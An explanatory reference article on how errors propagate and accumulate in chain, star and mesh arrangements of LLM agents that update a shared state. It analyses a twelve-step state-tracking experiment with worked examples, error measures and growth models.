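# How reasoning errors accumulate in chains, stars and meshes of LLM agents that update a shared state

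## LLM agents, shared state and three ways to connect them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. A multi-agent system is a set of calls to such models in which the output of one call becomes part of the input of another. Developers build these systems to split long jobs into short ones, to collect several attempts at the same question, or to let one model check another's work. A mistake in one output can become a premise of the next. How far the mistake spreads depends partly on which agent reads which output and which agent writes the final result.

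The simplest agent is one call to a language model with its own prompt. It reads an input, writes an output and ends. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model instance with a role and a stored history, both of which go into the prompt. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an agent is a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, so one agent may involve many model calls.

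The shared state is the record that agents read and update to carry results forward. In LangGraph, LangChain's software library for agent workflows, the state is a shared snapshot of the application, usually with a fixed set of typed fields. Functions read the state and return updates, and the links between functions determine what runs next. A state can be as large as a codebase, but one with a few fields is easier to study. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) uses a JSON object (a plain-text record with labelled fields) that holds a decimal number called Value, a letter A or B called Parity, and a small whole number called Level. A step is one update of the state.

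An example state has Value 48, Parity A and Level 4, and two rules update it. The first multiplies Value by 1.25 and adds twice the Level if Parity is A, or multiplies Value by 0.75 and subtracts twice the Level if Parity is B. The second then sets Parity to A if the new Value is below 70, and to B otherwise. The rules are a simplified version of those in Parks and Alharthi, with Level fixed at 4, and the numbers are made up for illustration. The correct new Value is 48 × 1.25 + 2 × 4 = 68, which is below 70, so the new state is Value 68, Parity A and Level 4.

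A task can be a useful test of LLM agents even if a pocket calculator would never get it wrong. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, to test how reliably a system of language models carries out a very long run of dependent steps. They point out that nobody needs the solution itself, since programmers have long had exact algorithms for the puzzle.

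Errors are easier to trace in tool-free tasks, where models work without a calculator, code or search, because a wrong final state comes from the models' own reading, arithmetic or rule-following. With tools, it may also come from a failed search or a faulty script, and a calculator would hide arithmetic slips. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) narrow the source of error further. They put a dictionary of words and integers into the prompt, name the words to look up at each turn, and ask for a running sum. The model needs no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so the remaining errors are in execution. Because the task is so controlled, the results provide little direct evidence about systems whose agents can run code.

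### One update in a chain, a star and a mesh

In a **chain**, one agent makes each step. The first agent reads the rules and the state 48, A, 4, and writes 68, A, 4. The second agent reads the rules and 68, A, 4, but never sees the 48 or the first agent's reasoning. If the first agent had written 71 instead of 68, the second would start from 71 and have nothing to check it against. Parks and Alharthi clear each agent's context between steps so that errors can pass only through the state.

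In a **star**, several agents report to a hub, which writes the result. Parks and Alharthi place four "leaf" agents around a judge. Each leaf reads the same state, 48, A, 4, and writes a complete new state without seeing the others' work. The judge then reads the four proposals together with the rules and the original state. It is prompted to do its own calculation if it suspects errors, so it may write a state that no leaf proposed. Only the judge's state goes to the next step.

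The aggregation rule turns several proposals into one, and it affects the result even in this small case. Suppose three leaves write 68 and one writes 71. A majority vote gives 68, while an average gives 68.75, which carries a quarter of the one leaf's error into the next step. A judge that recalculates might produce either figure, or a new mistake.

In a **mesh**, agents read each other's answers directly before the group settles on a result. In Parks and Alharthi's version, four agents write proposals independently. Each then reads all the first-round proposals, along with the rules and the original state, and writes a revised answer. A majority vote over the revised answers determines the state for the next step. The agent that wrote 71 sees three 68s and may correct itself, though an agent that wrote 68 may also switch to 71.

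### Links, speaking order and names

A communication graph has one node per agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output enters another's prompt. Because the graph alone doesn't fully describe a system, *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) also specifies the activation schedule (who speaks in which round) and the aggregation rule, and treats all three as separate choices.

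Their star shows why, because the central agent decides first and four peripheral agents read that decision before making their own. The central agent then reads their answers and decides again. The star of Parks and Alharthi has the same layout, with one agent in the middle and four around it, but its peripheral agents answer without seeing the central agent's decision. When all four read that decision first, an early mistake at the centre reaches all of them and their answers are no longer independent.

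Speaking order can also make sparse and dense networks harder to tell apart. Shen and colleagues run their agents in sequence, even in the graph they call "full". Each agent acts only after every agent it listens to has produced an output, so within a round the first agent hears no one and the last hears all the others. *COOP$^2$* (2026) uses the same wiring, with each agent broadcasting to all who follow, but calls it a "chain". In the fully connected network of Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, all five agents speak at once in every round and read the previous round's answers.

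The meaning of "mesh" also varies between papers. In Parks and Alharthi's mesh, all four agents see every proposal. Chataigner and colleagues use the word only for a five-agent network in which each agent hears three others, and call the network where each hears all four others "fully connected". Kim and colleagues call all-to-all discussion "decentralized". *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common division into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared-message-pool systems. The last category describes where messages are stored more than which agents hear which others.

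Chains also differ, less visibly, in what their agents do. In Parks and Alharthi's chain, the second agent carries out a new step and cannot recover the 48. In the chain of Chataigner and colleagues, five agents judge the same case in turn, for instance whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each agent passes on its decision and justification, which are an opinion on the case rather than a step in a longer calculation. Every later agent also has the full facts of the case, and so has the evidence it would need to overturn that opinion.

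### Duplicated work and divided work

Several agents can do the same step (redundancy) or different parts of a job (divided work). Either arrangement can have a hub in the middle, and diagrams of the two look identical.

Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) describes a design in which a central model analyses a task, chooses subtasks, assigns them to worker models and combines their results. The centralized systems of Kim and colleagues work similarly. In one of their examples, a crafting task in the game Minecraft, one agent looks up a recipe, another checks the inventory and a third does the crafting. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models whole trees of such agents, in which each agent receives different items and passes a summary upward. If one worker misreports its item, the hub may notice that the report conflicts with the others, or redo the work itself, but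 it cannot correct the mistake by majority vote because no other worker has looked at that item.

When several agents attempt the same task, they can outvote an error only if something compares their answers. Kim and colleagues also test an "independent" arrangement in which agents work without contact and an aggregator joins their outputs without voting or cross-checking. Every agent sends its output to one place, as in a star, but the merging step removes no errors.

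Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat delegation and redundancy separately in their mathematics. Delegation divides the work, which gives each agent a short, fresh context, but information can be lost at the handoff. Redundancy adds attempts, and their value depends on how often they fail together. A system can use both. Meyerson and colleagues split a long puzzle solution into single-move steps, then have several agents attempt each step and vote. In *Parallelism Meets Adaptiveness* (2025), agents split a task into subtasks, and only the ambiguous or high-stakes ones go to more than one agent. So a finding about "stars" or "centralized systems" is about delegation if the agents around the hub did different jobs, and bears on redundancy only if they attempted the same step.

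### Kinds of error

An agent that writes 71 when the answer is 68 has made a *numerical deviation*. The error has a size and a direction, so averaging 71 with more accurate proposals can shrink it.

A *wrong discrete choice* is an error with no intermediate values, such as answering B when A is right, moving a disk illegally, or answering yes instead of no. Voting suits such errors, but averaging makes no sense for them. A small deviation can also lead to a wrong discrete choice by pushing a number over a threshold. An agent that writes 71 instead of 68 will also write Parity B if it follows the second rule correctly.

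The remaining kind is a *false claim that others repeat*. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, define an "atomic falsehood" as a minimal statement that contradicts the task's reference answer, or that the evidence available to the agent contradicts or fails to support. Another agent adopts the falsehood when its output implies the claim or depends on it. Suppose one agent wrongly states that a program needs version 2 of a software library. A second agent adopts the claim if it writes an installation script for version 2, even without repeating the statement, but not if it mentions the claim in order to reject it. There is no obvious way to measure how far such an error is from the truth, so Xie and colleagues count the agents that adopt it. They call it false consensus when the average share of agents holding the claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several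 rounds.

### Three measures of how wrong a run is

The per-step error is the distance between the shared state and the correct state after a given step. If *x\*ₜ* is the correct number after step *t* and *x̂ₜ* is the number in the state, the error is |*x\*ₜ* − *x̂ₜ*|. The cumulative error is the sum of these distances from the first step to the latest. The example, continued for three steps and again with illustrative figures, shows how differently the two errors behave. The only mistake is the 71 at the first step; the later agents apply both rules correctly.

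| Step | Correct Value and Parity | Actual Value and Parity | Per-step error in Value | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68, A | 71, B | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 93, B | 45.25, A | 47.75 | 50.75 |
| 3 | 61.75, A | 64.56, A | 2.81 | 53.56 |

The wrong letter makes the second agent apply the wrong rule, and the deviation grows from 3 to almost 48. At the next step the two paths happen to come close together again, and the per-step error falls below its initial value. The cumulative error cannot fall, because it is a sum of distances, which are never negative. It can therefore be high even when the final state is nearly correct. It also depends on the units and the number of steps, so it can rank arrangements on one task but means little across tasks.

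The third measure is the probability that the final result is correct. It ignores how far off a wrong result is, so Values of 61.76 and 500 both count as failures. Meyerson and colleagues write the chance of a faultless run as the product of the chances of getting each step right. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the product over *t* steps is *pᵗ*, which Sinha and colleagues use as a first approximation. Anchan and Sen build the same all-or-nothing condition into their model.

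Kim and colleagues instead define the error rate as the fraction of tasks that a system fails to complete successfully. They count a run that goes wrong and recovers as a success, but it is a failure under the product. Sinha and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by reporting step accuracy alongside task accuracy. Step accuracy measures whether an update was right given the state it started from, so steps 2 and 3 in the table would pass. Task accuracy measures whether the run has been free of mistakes so far, so the example fails from step 1 onward.

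### Fresh errors and planted errors

A fresh error is one an agent makes by itself while carrying out a step, and a planted error is one experimenters insert to see how far it spreads. Shen and colleagues plant errors by rewriting one agent's system prompt so that the agent gives a wrong answer, then check whether the group's final answer changes. Chataigner and colleagues instead replace an agent's response with a prepared text, so they control the exact wording that the other agents read.

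The two designs measure different things. In an experiment with fresh errors, the result depends on how often agents err, how their errors combine and how many errors later agents repair. In an experiment with a planted error, the researchers put the error in a known place and measure only how far it spreads. An arrangement could do well on one test and badly on the other, for instance if its links let agents correct many small errors but also carry one confidently stated falsehood to every agent.

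Planted content can be true. Chataigner and colleagues insert stereotyped judgements about men and women, which are sometimes right about the individual case. They compare each run with a second run that has the same random seeds but no insertion. Their main measure counts the decisions that differ between the two runs, including those that changed from wrong to right.

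## The twelve-step state-tracking experiment

In May 2026 Parks and Alharthi gave the same small calculation to a chain, a star and a mesh of language-model agents. Each arrangement updated a shared state twelve times without tools, and the experimenters compared the states with the correct ones. They ran 100 trials per condition with the same model and rules. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because many studies of agent networks also change the agents' roles or division of work when they change how the agents are connected. The number of model calls per step still differs, with one in the chain, five in the star and eight in the mesh.

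### The state and its three rules

The example in the previous section used the task's three fields, Value, Parity and Level, but held Level at 4 and left out an adjustment to Value. In the full task, Level varies, and each agent applies three rules in a fixed order because each rule depends on the result of the one before.

Rule 1 uses the formulas from that example to produce a raw value, which is 1.25 × Value + 2 × Level for Parity A and 0.75 × Value − 2 × Level for Parity B. The agent keeps all the decimals for the next rule.

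Rule 2 depends on the decimal part of the raw value. If that part is 0.5 or more, the agent adds 1.5 to the raw value. If it is above zero but below 0.5, the agent subtracts 0.5, and if it is exactly zero, the agent multiplies the raw value by 1.1. The result, to two decimal places, is the new Value. The new Parity is again A if the new Value is below 70 and B otherwise.

Rule 3 changes the Level, which must stay between 1 and 9. The printed wording contradicts itself, but the likeliest reading is this:

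- If the new Value is below 60, Level falls by 1 if it was at least 4, and by 2 if it was lower.
- If the new Parity is B and the new Value is between 60 and 90, Level falls by 1.
- In all other cases Level rises by 2.

A small error in the Value can be almost harmless or give the next agent a completely different number, depending on where it occurs. If later decisions stay the same, the next step enlarges the error by a quarter under Parity A and shrinks it by a quarter under Parity B. If the error also pushes the decimal part of the raw value across 0.5, the new Value changes by a further 2. An error that moves the Value across 70 has a much larger effect because it switches Parity. Near 70, the two formulas in Rule 1 give results that differ by 35 + 4 × Level, which ranges from 39 to 71 (a calculation made for this reference).

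### Calls, prompts and sampling

All the agents are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model family's training data at 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At the end of 2026 this model is old and small, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to how a current frontier model would do on the same task. A weak model is still useful for studying error growth, because a model that made no errors would leave nothing to compare.

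The chain has twelve agents, one for each step. Each agent's output must begin with a "Reasoning" field, where the agent writes out its arithmetic before giving the three new values.

The star's four leaves write out their working in the same way. The judge is allowed to recalculate the step, but its output format has no "Reasoning" field, and its prompt ends with "No explanation, no extra text." Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does no hidden reasoning before it answers, so to recalculate the step, the judge would have to apply all three rules without writing down any intermediate results. Copying the proposal that looks best is far easier, so the judge may have acted more as a selector among the four answers than as an independent check on them.

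The same restriction applies to the mesh, whose agents write out their working in the first round but not when they revise. The majority vote compares the revised answers to two decimal places. In a strict vote, two agents whose Values differ by even 0.01 count as disagreeing, and a two-two split needs a tie-breaking rule.

Parks and Alharthi set the temperature to 0.8, and the printed command also sets a second parameter, top-p, to 0.5. A language model picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities, and the temperature controls how far it departs from the most likely one. A temperature of 0.8 alone would probably allow a good deal of variety among four leaves with identical prompts. A top-p of 0.5 reduces that variety by limiting the model to the smallest group of likely tokens that together hold at least half the probability. When a single token holds at least half, the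 model always picks it. Most tokens in step-by-step arithmetic are probably of that kind, so the four leaves may often have produced the same calculation, including the same mistake, leaving the judge with no alternative to choose.

The command also limits each reply to 250 tokens, including the written working. Applying three rules with decimal arithmetic could use all of them. A reply cut off partway is not valid JSON, so the program must retry, keep the old state or fill in something else. Which of these it does could affect the measured error, regardless of how well the agents reason.

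### A slip of 0.5 followed by hand

An example of how the rules affect one mistake starts from Value 50.2, Parity A and Level 3. The raw value is 50.2 × 1.25 + 2 × 3 = 68.75. Its decimal part is above 0.5, so the new Value is 70.25, the new Parity is B, and Level falls to 2.

Suppose the first agent makes an error of 0.5 and writes a raw value of 68.25. Rule 2 then requires it to subtract 0.5 instead of adding 1.5, which gives 67.75. Because that is below 70, the agent writes Parity A, and Level rises to 5 instead of falling to 2. One wrong digit has now caused errors in all three fields. The table shows both cases over twelve steps, assuming every later agent applies the rules perfectly. The figures were calculated for this reference, with halves rounded up.

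| Step | Correct state | State after the slip | Per-step error in Value | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.25, B, 2 | 67.75, A, 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 50.19, A, 1 | 96.19, B, 7 | 46.00 | 48.50 |
| 3 | 66.24, A, 3 | 57.64, A, 6 | 8.60 | 57.10 |
| 4 | 90.30, B, 5 | 83.55, B, 5 | 6.75 | 63.85 |
| 5 | 59.23, A, 4 | 54.16, A, 4 | 5.07 | 68.92 |
| 6 | 81.54, B, 3 | 77.20, B, 3 | 4.34 | 73.26 |
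| 7 | 54.66, A, 1 | 53.40, A, 1 | 1.26 | 74.52 |
| 8 | 69.83, A, 3 | 70.25, B, 1 | 0.42 | 74.94 |
| 9 | 92.79, B, 5 | 52.19, A, 1 | 40.60 | 115.54 |
| 10 | 61.09, A, 7 | 66.74, A, 3 | 5.65 | 121.19 |
| 11 | 89.86, B, 6 | 88.93, B, 2 | 0.93 | 122.12 |
| 12 | 54.90, A, 5 | 64.20, A, 4 | 9.30 | 131.42 |

At step 2, the wrong Parity makes the second agent use the wrong formula, and the gap between the two Values jumps to 46. By step 4, both paths have the same Parity and Level, and for a while the effect of the mistake seems to be fading. At step 8, the Values are only 0.42 apart, but they lie on opposite sides of 70. One step later the gap is above 40 again, although no agent has made a new mistake since the first step.

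Measured only at step 8, this run would have looked nearly perfect. Parity and Level would have revealed the problem, but the error measure covers only the Value. Similarly, the result would have been bad if the run had stopped at step 9 but good if it had stopped at step 11. A sum over all twelve steps depends less on where a run stops, which is a reasonable argument for using it.

### Results for the three arrangements

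The chain had by far the largest cumulative error, while the star did worst when the experimenters shifted the Value by 15 and compared final results.

| Measure | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cumulative error after 12 steps | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| The same figure divided by 12 (calculated for this reference) | 175 | 103 | 99 |
| Mean difference in final Value after a planted shift of 15 | 238 | 247 | 444 |

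The chain's cumulative error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, so the star and mesh differed by only about 5%. On this measure, having several agents instead of one work on each step made far more difference than whether those agents reported to a judge or revised their answers and voted.

Some of the gain could come from giving the model another look at the problem, though, rather than from merging answers. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a chain in which each agent makes its calculation, checks it and writes a second version, which would also use more model calls per step.

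Parks and Alharthi also measured how quickly the agents came to agree. For the star and the mesh, they calculated the average distance between the agents' Values at each step, then the logarithm of its ratio from one step to the next. They call the mean of these logarithms the "consensus decay" rate. Disagreement shrank in both arrangements but did not shrink in the chain. It shrank fastest in the star, where it fell sharply in the early steps.

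That last result needs care because a chain has only one agent at each step, so there is no disagreement to measure. Parks and Alharthi use the distance from the correct Value instead. The chain's figure therefore measures accuracy, while the other two measure agreement, which agents can reach on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. The averaging also discards most of the data. When one adds the logarithms of successive ratios, the intermediate steps cancel, and the result depends only on the first and last disagreement. In the worked example, the same formula would compare the error of 2.50 at step 1 with the error of 9.30 at step 12 and ignore the two jumps in between.

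### Slopes of the cumulative curves

Parks and Alharthi plot the cumulative error after each step. The chain's curve rises steadily, which they describe as consistent with errors accumulating in sequence. The curves for the star and the mesh are flatter.

Cumulative error can't fall in any arrangement, so its rise is not evidence that errors accumulate. It would also rise if the agents made one mistake and slowly corrected it, or if they made a small, unrelated error at every step and carried none of them forward.

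Between two neighbouring steps, the curve rises by exactly the per-step error of the later one, so a steeper curve means a state further from the truth. The chain's steeper curve is therefore evidence that its states were worse. The change in slope shows whether its errors also grew. If the curve is close to a straight line, the agents at step 12 were about as far off as the agents at step 3. If it bends upward, errors were building up, as the noise model that Parks and Alharthi propose for the chain predicts. A plot of the per-step error would show this directly, although the jumps in the worked example suggest that single runs would look very jagged.

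### Errors larger than the rules allow

The size of the totals is a more serious problem. A calculation made for this reference shows that if a state has a Value between 34.5 and 115.5, a Parity that matches the Value, and a Level from 1 to 9, the correct next Value always lies in the same range. The highest possible result is 115.5, from Value 69.60, Parity A and Level 9, which give a raw value of exactly 105 that is then multiplied by 1.1. The lowest is 34.50, from Value 70.67, Parity B and Level 9. The ambiguity in Rule 3 does not affect these limits, because they hold for every permitted Level.

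Two Values inside the range that correct play never leaves can differ by at most 81, so the largest possible error at all twelve steps would add up to 972. The chain's mean cumulative error is 2,094, and even the star's is 1,184, so some runs in each of the three arrangements must have left that range.

This conclusion might not hold if the starting Value were in the thousands, because ordinary slips could then produce huge gaps. Parks and Alharthi do not appear to state the starting Value. With Parity B, correct steps would reduce a Value that large by roughly a quarter each time, so the correct path itself would begin far outside the range. The rules' thresholds of 60, 70 and 90 make such a high start seem unlikely.

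It is more likely that some agents wrote absurd numbers. Suppose the first agent in the worked example correctly calculates 70.25 but writes 702.5. The next agents accept that as a valid Value with Parity B, and each correct update reduces it by about a quarter, to 518.38, then 376.29, then 263.72. At step 7 it is back in the normal range, but the cumulative error is already about 1,762. After twelve steps the cumulative error is about 1,926, so a single misplaced decimal point would account for nearly all of the chain's average.

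Negative numbers would cause more trouble. They always have Parity A, so Rule 1 multiplies them by 1.25 at every step. Once a Value is far enough below zero, the added Level cannot bring it back above zero. Rule 2, read literally, has no case for a negative decimal part, so the agent would have to invent one.

None of this proves that misplaced decimals or negative Values occurred. But Parks and Alharthi did see outlier runs, which they attribute to occasional failures of reasoning, and they plotted medians in their stepwise curves for that reason. A median hides a minority of extreme runs, while the mean totals in the table include them, so the totals may reflect errors that the curves don't show.

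If most of the chain's extra error comes from a few absurd Values, redundancy may help the star and the mesh because a judge or a vote easily rejects 702.5 when three other proposals are near 70. This would be a useful and probably robust benefit, but the paper's mathematics describes a different one, the averaging of many small independent deviations. An arrangement could have one benefit without the other.

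### The planted shift of 15

To test sensitivity, Parks and Alharthi added 15 to the Value in the input, ran the system to the end, and measured how far the final Value was from that of a run without the shift. The mean distance was 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. The difference of 9 between chain and mesh is small relative to the distances themselves, so only the star differs notably.

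Parks and Alharthi treat the test as a measure of robustness, and the ranking matches their prediction from the graph. But whether the star's poor result is a warning against hubs depends on where the error enters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "common exposure", in which every agent that reads the shared input receives the same planted error, from "localized exposure", in which only one agent does. A shift in the input state appears to be common exposure, since all four leaves and the judge see the shifted Value. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the number is wrong, and no agent has a clean copy to compare it with.

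Under those conditions, an agent that makes no errors will pass the shift on. Applying the rules correctly for twelve steps, with the same Parity and Level, gives 92.29 from a start of 65.2 and 54.90 from a start of 50.2. The final difference is 37.39, about two and a half times the original shift (again calculated for this reference). A faultless system would therefore get a sensitivity score of 37 from this starting point, while a system that ignored its input and always wrote 50 would score zero. Low sensitivity is desirable when one agent's message is wrong and others could correct it, but the ideal score here is much less clear.

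The measured scores, at 16 to 30 times the planted shift, are also far above what the rules alone can produce. If both runs finish inside the normal range, their final Values can't be more than 81 apart. So fresh errors must have contributed heavily, probably including some of the absurd kind. Because the agents sample their answers at random, two runs with no planted shift could also end far apart. The formula doesn't subtract a baseline for this, so the effect of the planted shift of 15 can't be separated from the ordinary scatter of final Values.

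The star's 444 may still reflect a real weakness. Every state passes through the judge, which has no room to write out its arithmetic, and any wrong output it gives becomes the next state without a vote. The cumulative results fit this explanation less well, because the same judge kept the average error below that of the other two arrangements. Planting the error in one leaf's proposal, or in the judge's output at one step, would test the hub much more directly.

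### Two readings of the third rule

Parks and Alharthi tell the agent to raise Level by 2 in "ALL" cases except when Parity is B and Value is between 60 and 90. The prompt then lists "the remaining cases", in which the new Value is below 60 and Level falls. Read literally, the first instruction already covers these cases, so an agent must decide which part of the rule to ignore.

The agent's choice of reading has large effects. In the worked example, the correct state after step 2 is 50.19, A, 1 on the more likely reading, but 50.19, A, 4 for an agent that follows the first sentence literally. The Values are equal, so the difference does not yet add to the measured error. At step 3 the two readings give Values of 66.24 and 72.24, on different sides of 70, and at step 4 they give 90.30 and 47.68. By a calculation made for this reference, an agent that kept to the literal reading for all twelve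 steps, with perfect arithmetic, would have a cumulative error of about 269, twice that produced by the slip of 0.5.

Part of the measured error may come from agents interpreting Rule 3 differently from how it is coded in the scoring program. A vote can help if only some agents choose the literal reading, but merging answers won't help if the prompt leads nearly all of them to it, because all four leaves and the judge read the same text. The scoring program must contain one version of the rule, and comparing that version with the states the model wrote would show how often the interpretations differed.

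### Code and later work

The material for such a check should exist. Parks and Alharthi say they release their configuration files and evaluation programs, and they give the exact model version and the single command that starts all the trials. The experiments ran on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, so repeating them should be fairly cheap. Parks and Alharthi expect small variations between repetitions because the model samples its answers.

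No one appears to have published a replication with language models. *Multi-Agent LLM Topology Diagnostics with Successor Representation*, by the software blogger Kim, recalculates only the matrices behind the predictions and uses a chain in which neighbours influence each other in both directions.

Yu and colleagues published the closest later experiment in November 2026. They compare six workflows, including a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate and a mesh. One of their three models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is a larger relative of the model in the twelve-step task. Their agents answer questions that require facts from several documents. For each question, the researchers run the system once normally and once with a planted error, and a separate language model scores how far the content of each message has changed.

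This design avoids two of the problems with the planted shift. Yu and colleagues test exposing one agent separately from exposing all of them, and they judge whether the final answer is correct separately from how much it changed, so a correction doesn't count as damage. But their agents don't carry a number through a long series of updates, and their main measurements concern planted errors, so we can't use their results to confirm or refute the chain's total of 2,094.

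A repeat of the twelve-step experiment would be most useful if it saved every intermediate state and reported medians as well as means. The per-step errors of all 300 unshifted runs would show whether the chain was slightly worse in almost all of them or far worse in a few.

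## How errors build up along a chain

A chain has no judge or vote, so each agent starts from whatever the previous one wrote. The damage from an error depends on its size and on how later updates to the state change it. Parks and Alharthi express both in a one-line equation. We can use it to work out what shapes an error curve can take and how far their own task departs from the equation's assumptions.

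### From one slip to a growth law

Let *τ* be the rule that turns one correct Value into the next, so that *x\*ₜ* = *τ*(*x\*ₜ₋₁*). Each agent applies the rule to the Value it receives and adds a fresh error *ηₜ*, which gives *x̂ₜ* = *τ*(*x̂ₜ₋₁*) + *ηₜ*. The signed error is *eₜ* = *x̂ₜ* − *x\*ₜ*, and its absolute size is the per-step error. If the rule is close to a straight line with slope *L*, it multiplies the incoming error by *L*:

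*eₜ* = *L* · *eₜ₋₁* + *ηₜ*

Starting from a correct state and substituting repeatedly gives

*eₜ* = *ηₜ* + *L* · *ηₜ₋₁* + *L*² · *ηₜ₋₂* + … + *L*ᵗ⁻¹ · *η₁*

The error at any step is therefore the sum of all the slips so far, each multiplied by *L* once for every step since it happened.

When *L* is 1, every slip stays in the state at full size. If the slips are independent and average zero, with a root-mean-square size of *σ*, their mean squares add up to *tσ*² after *t* steps, so the typical error is *σ*√*t*. This grows more slowly than *t* because positive and negative slips partly cancel. The cumulative error is then about *σ*(√1 + √2 + … + √*T*), which is close to ⅔*σT*^(3/2). Parks and Alharthi give this last expression as an upper limit, but the sum is slightly larger (29.2*σ* against 27.7*σ* for twelve steps), though it still grows roughly as *T*^(3/2).

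Slips in the same direction don't cancel. If every agent adds the same bias *b*, the error after *t* steps is *bt*, and the cumulative error over *T* steps is *bT*(*T* + 1)/2, which grows as *T*². An agent that always rounds up, or always follows the wrong reading of an ambiguous rule, has this kind of bias. In their introduction, Parks and Alharthi attribute the chain's drift to a "small non-zero bias" in each agent, but their equation assumes slips that average zero.

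When *L* is below 1, the effect of old slips fades. The series 1 + *L*² + *L*⁴ + … converges, so the typical error levels off at *σ*/√(1 − *L*²), and the error from a constant bias levels off at *b*/(1 − *L*). The cumulative error still rises, but linearly. When *L* is above 1, the earliest slips come to dominate and the error grows exponentially, as *L*ᵗ.

The table, calculated for this reference, compares the cases over twelve steps. The random slips have a typical size of 1, and the constant bias is 1.

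| Slope *L* | Random slips: error at step 12 | Random slips: cumulative error | Constant bias: error at step 12 | Constant bias: cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 17 | 3.9 | 36 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 29 | 12 | 78 |
| 1.25 | 19.4 | 88 | 54 | 223 |

### Slopes and jumps in the twelve-step task

Parks and Alharthi assume that *L* is at most 1 and justify this by noting that the task's state is bounded. But a bound on the state limits only how large an error can eventually get. An update rule can keep every number between fixed limits and still push nearby numbers apart at each step.

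Their own first rule has a slope of 1.25 under Parity A, so the assumption fails whenever the Parity is A. The slope under Parity B is 0.75, which partly offsets this. In the worked example of the previous section, the correct path applies the Parity A formula seven times and the Parity B formula five times. A tiny error at the start that never crossed a threshold would end up 1.25⁷ × 0.75⁵ ≈ 1.13 times its original size (calculated for this reference). A slope near 1 therefore describes the smooth part of the rule reasonably well.

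The thresholds are a bigger problem because no slope exists at a jump. In the same example, the split at 70 in step 8 multiplied the gap between the two Values by nearly 100, and the factor would have been larger if the Values had been closer together. Parks and Alharthi warn that sharp branching could change their prediction and that the straight-line approximation needs small errors, but the errors in their results are not small. To reach the chain's cumulative error of 2,094 with *L* = 1 and normally distributed slips, each agent's typical fresh error would have to be about 90, which is more than the greatest possible distance between two Values in the normal range. Even with a slope of 1.25 at every step, it would have to be about 30 (both figures calculated for this reference).

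More plausibly, small errors in this task stay small until one crosses a threshold. The gap between the two paths then jumps to tens of units and afterwards fluctuates without a trend, because agents that follow the rules keep both paths within the same range. If the jump happens early, the cumulative error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Comparing the totals after six and twelve steps would help tell these patterns apart. As calculated for this reference, the total should roughly double if per-step errors have levelled off, grow 2.7 times with random slips and *L* = 1, and grow 3.7 times with a constant bias.

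### The chance of a faultless run

If any wrong step spoils the result, a chain of *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p* will succeed with probability *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.99, the chain's probability of success is about 0.89 for twelve steps and 0.37 for a hundred.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, this is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks trivial on a one-step test makes the feasible task about ten times as long. They explicitly assume that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself.

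The second assumption makes *pⁿ* too pessimistic wherever later agents can notice and repair a mistake. Let *r* be the chance that an agent handed a wrong state writes a right one. The probability *cₜ* that the state is right after step *t* is then

*cₜ* = *p* · *cₜ₋₁* + *r* · (1 − *cₜ₋₁*)

With repair, the probability that the state is right settles at *r*/(1 − *p* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. If per-step accuracy *p* is 0.99 and the repair chance *r* is 0.1, about 91% of runs are in a right state at step 100, against 37% without repair. Lowering *r* to 0.01 gives 57% (figures calculated for this reference). So a modest ability to repair can matter more than further improving per-step accuracy, at least in long runs.

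How large *r* can be depends on the task. In the twelve-step chain it must be close to zero, since a wrong Value such as 71 looks as legitimate as the right one. It can be larger for errors that stop a program from compiling, because the failed compile reveals them.

A study by He provides a rare test of the all-or-nothing form on real multi-agent records. If each handoff independently produces a misunderstood brief with probability *q*, a run with *h* handoffs should contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ʰ. From 1,012 runs that other researchers had labelled for coordination failures, He estimates *q* at 0.061, or about one handoff in sixteen. At that rate, only about a third of runs with 17 handoffs would have no misunderstood brief. The evidence for the formula's shape comes almost entirely from one system, Magentic-One, because in most of the others the number of handoffs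 hardly varied or the trend was weak. According to He, runs that have gone wrong also tend to loop and log more handoffs, which would inflate the estimate.

### Information lost between agents

The repair chance has a ceiling, and information theory explains why. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *M₀* the original problem, and *M₁*, *M₂* and so on the messages that successive agents write, each reading only the one before. The data-processing inequality states that no message can contain more information about *Y* than its predecessor:

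*I*(*Y*; *Mₖ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Mₖ₋₁*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If two different problems lead to the same message, an agent that reads only the message can't tell which problem it came from, however capable the agent is.

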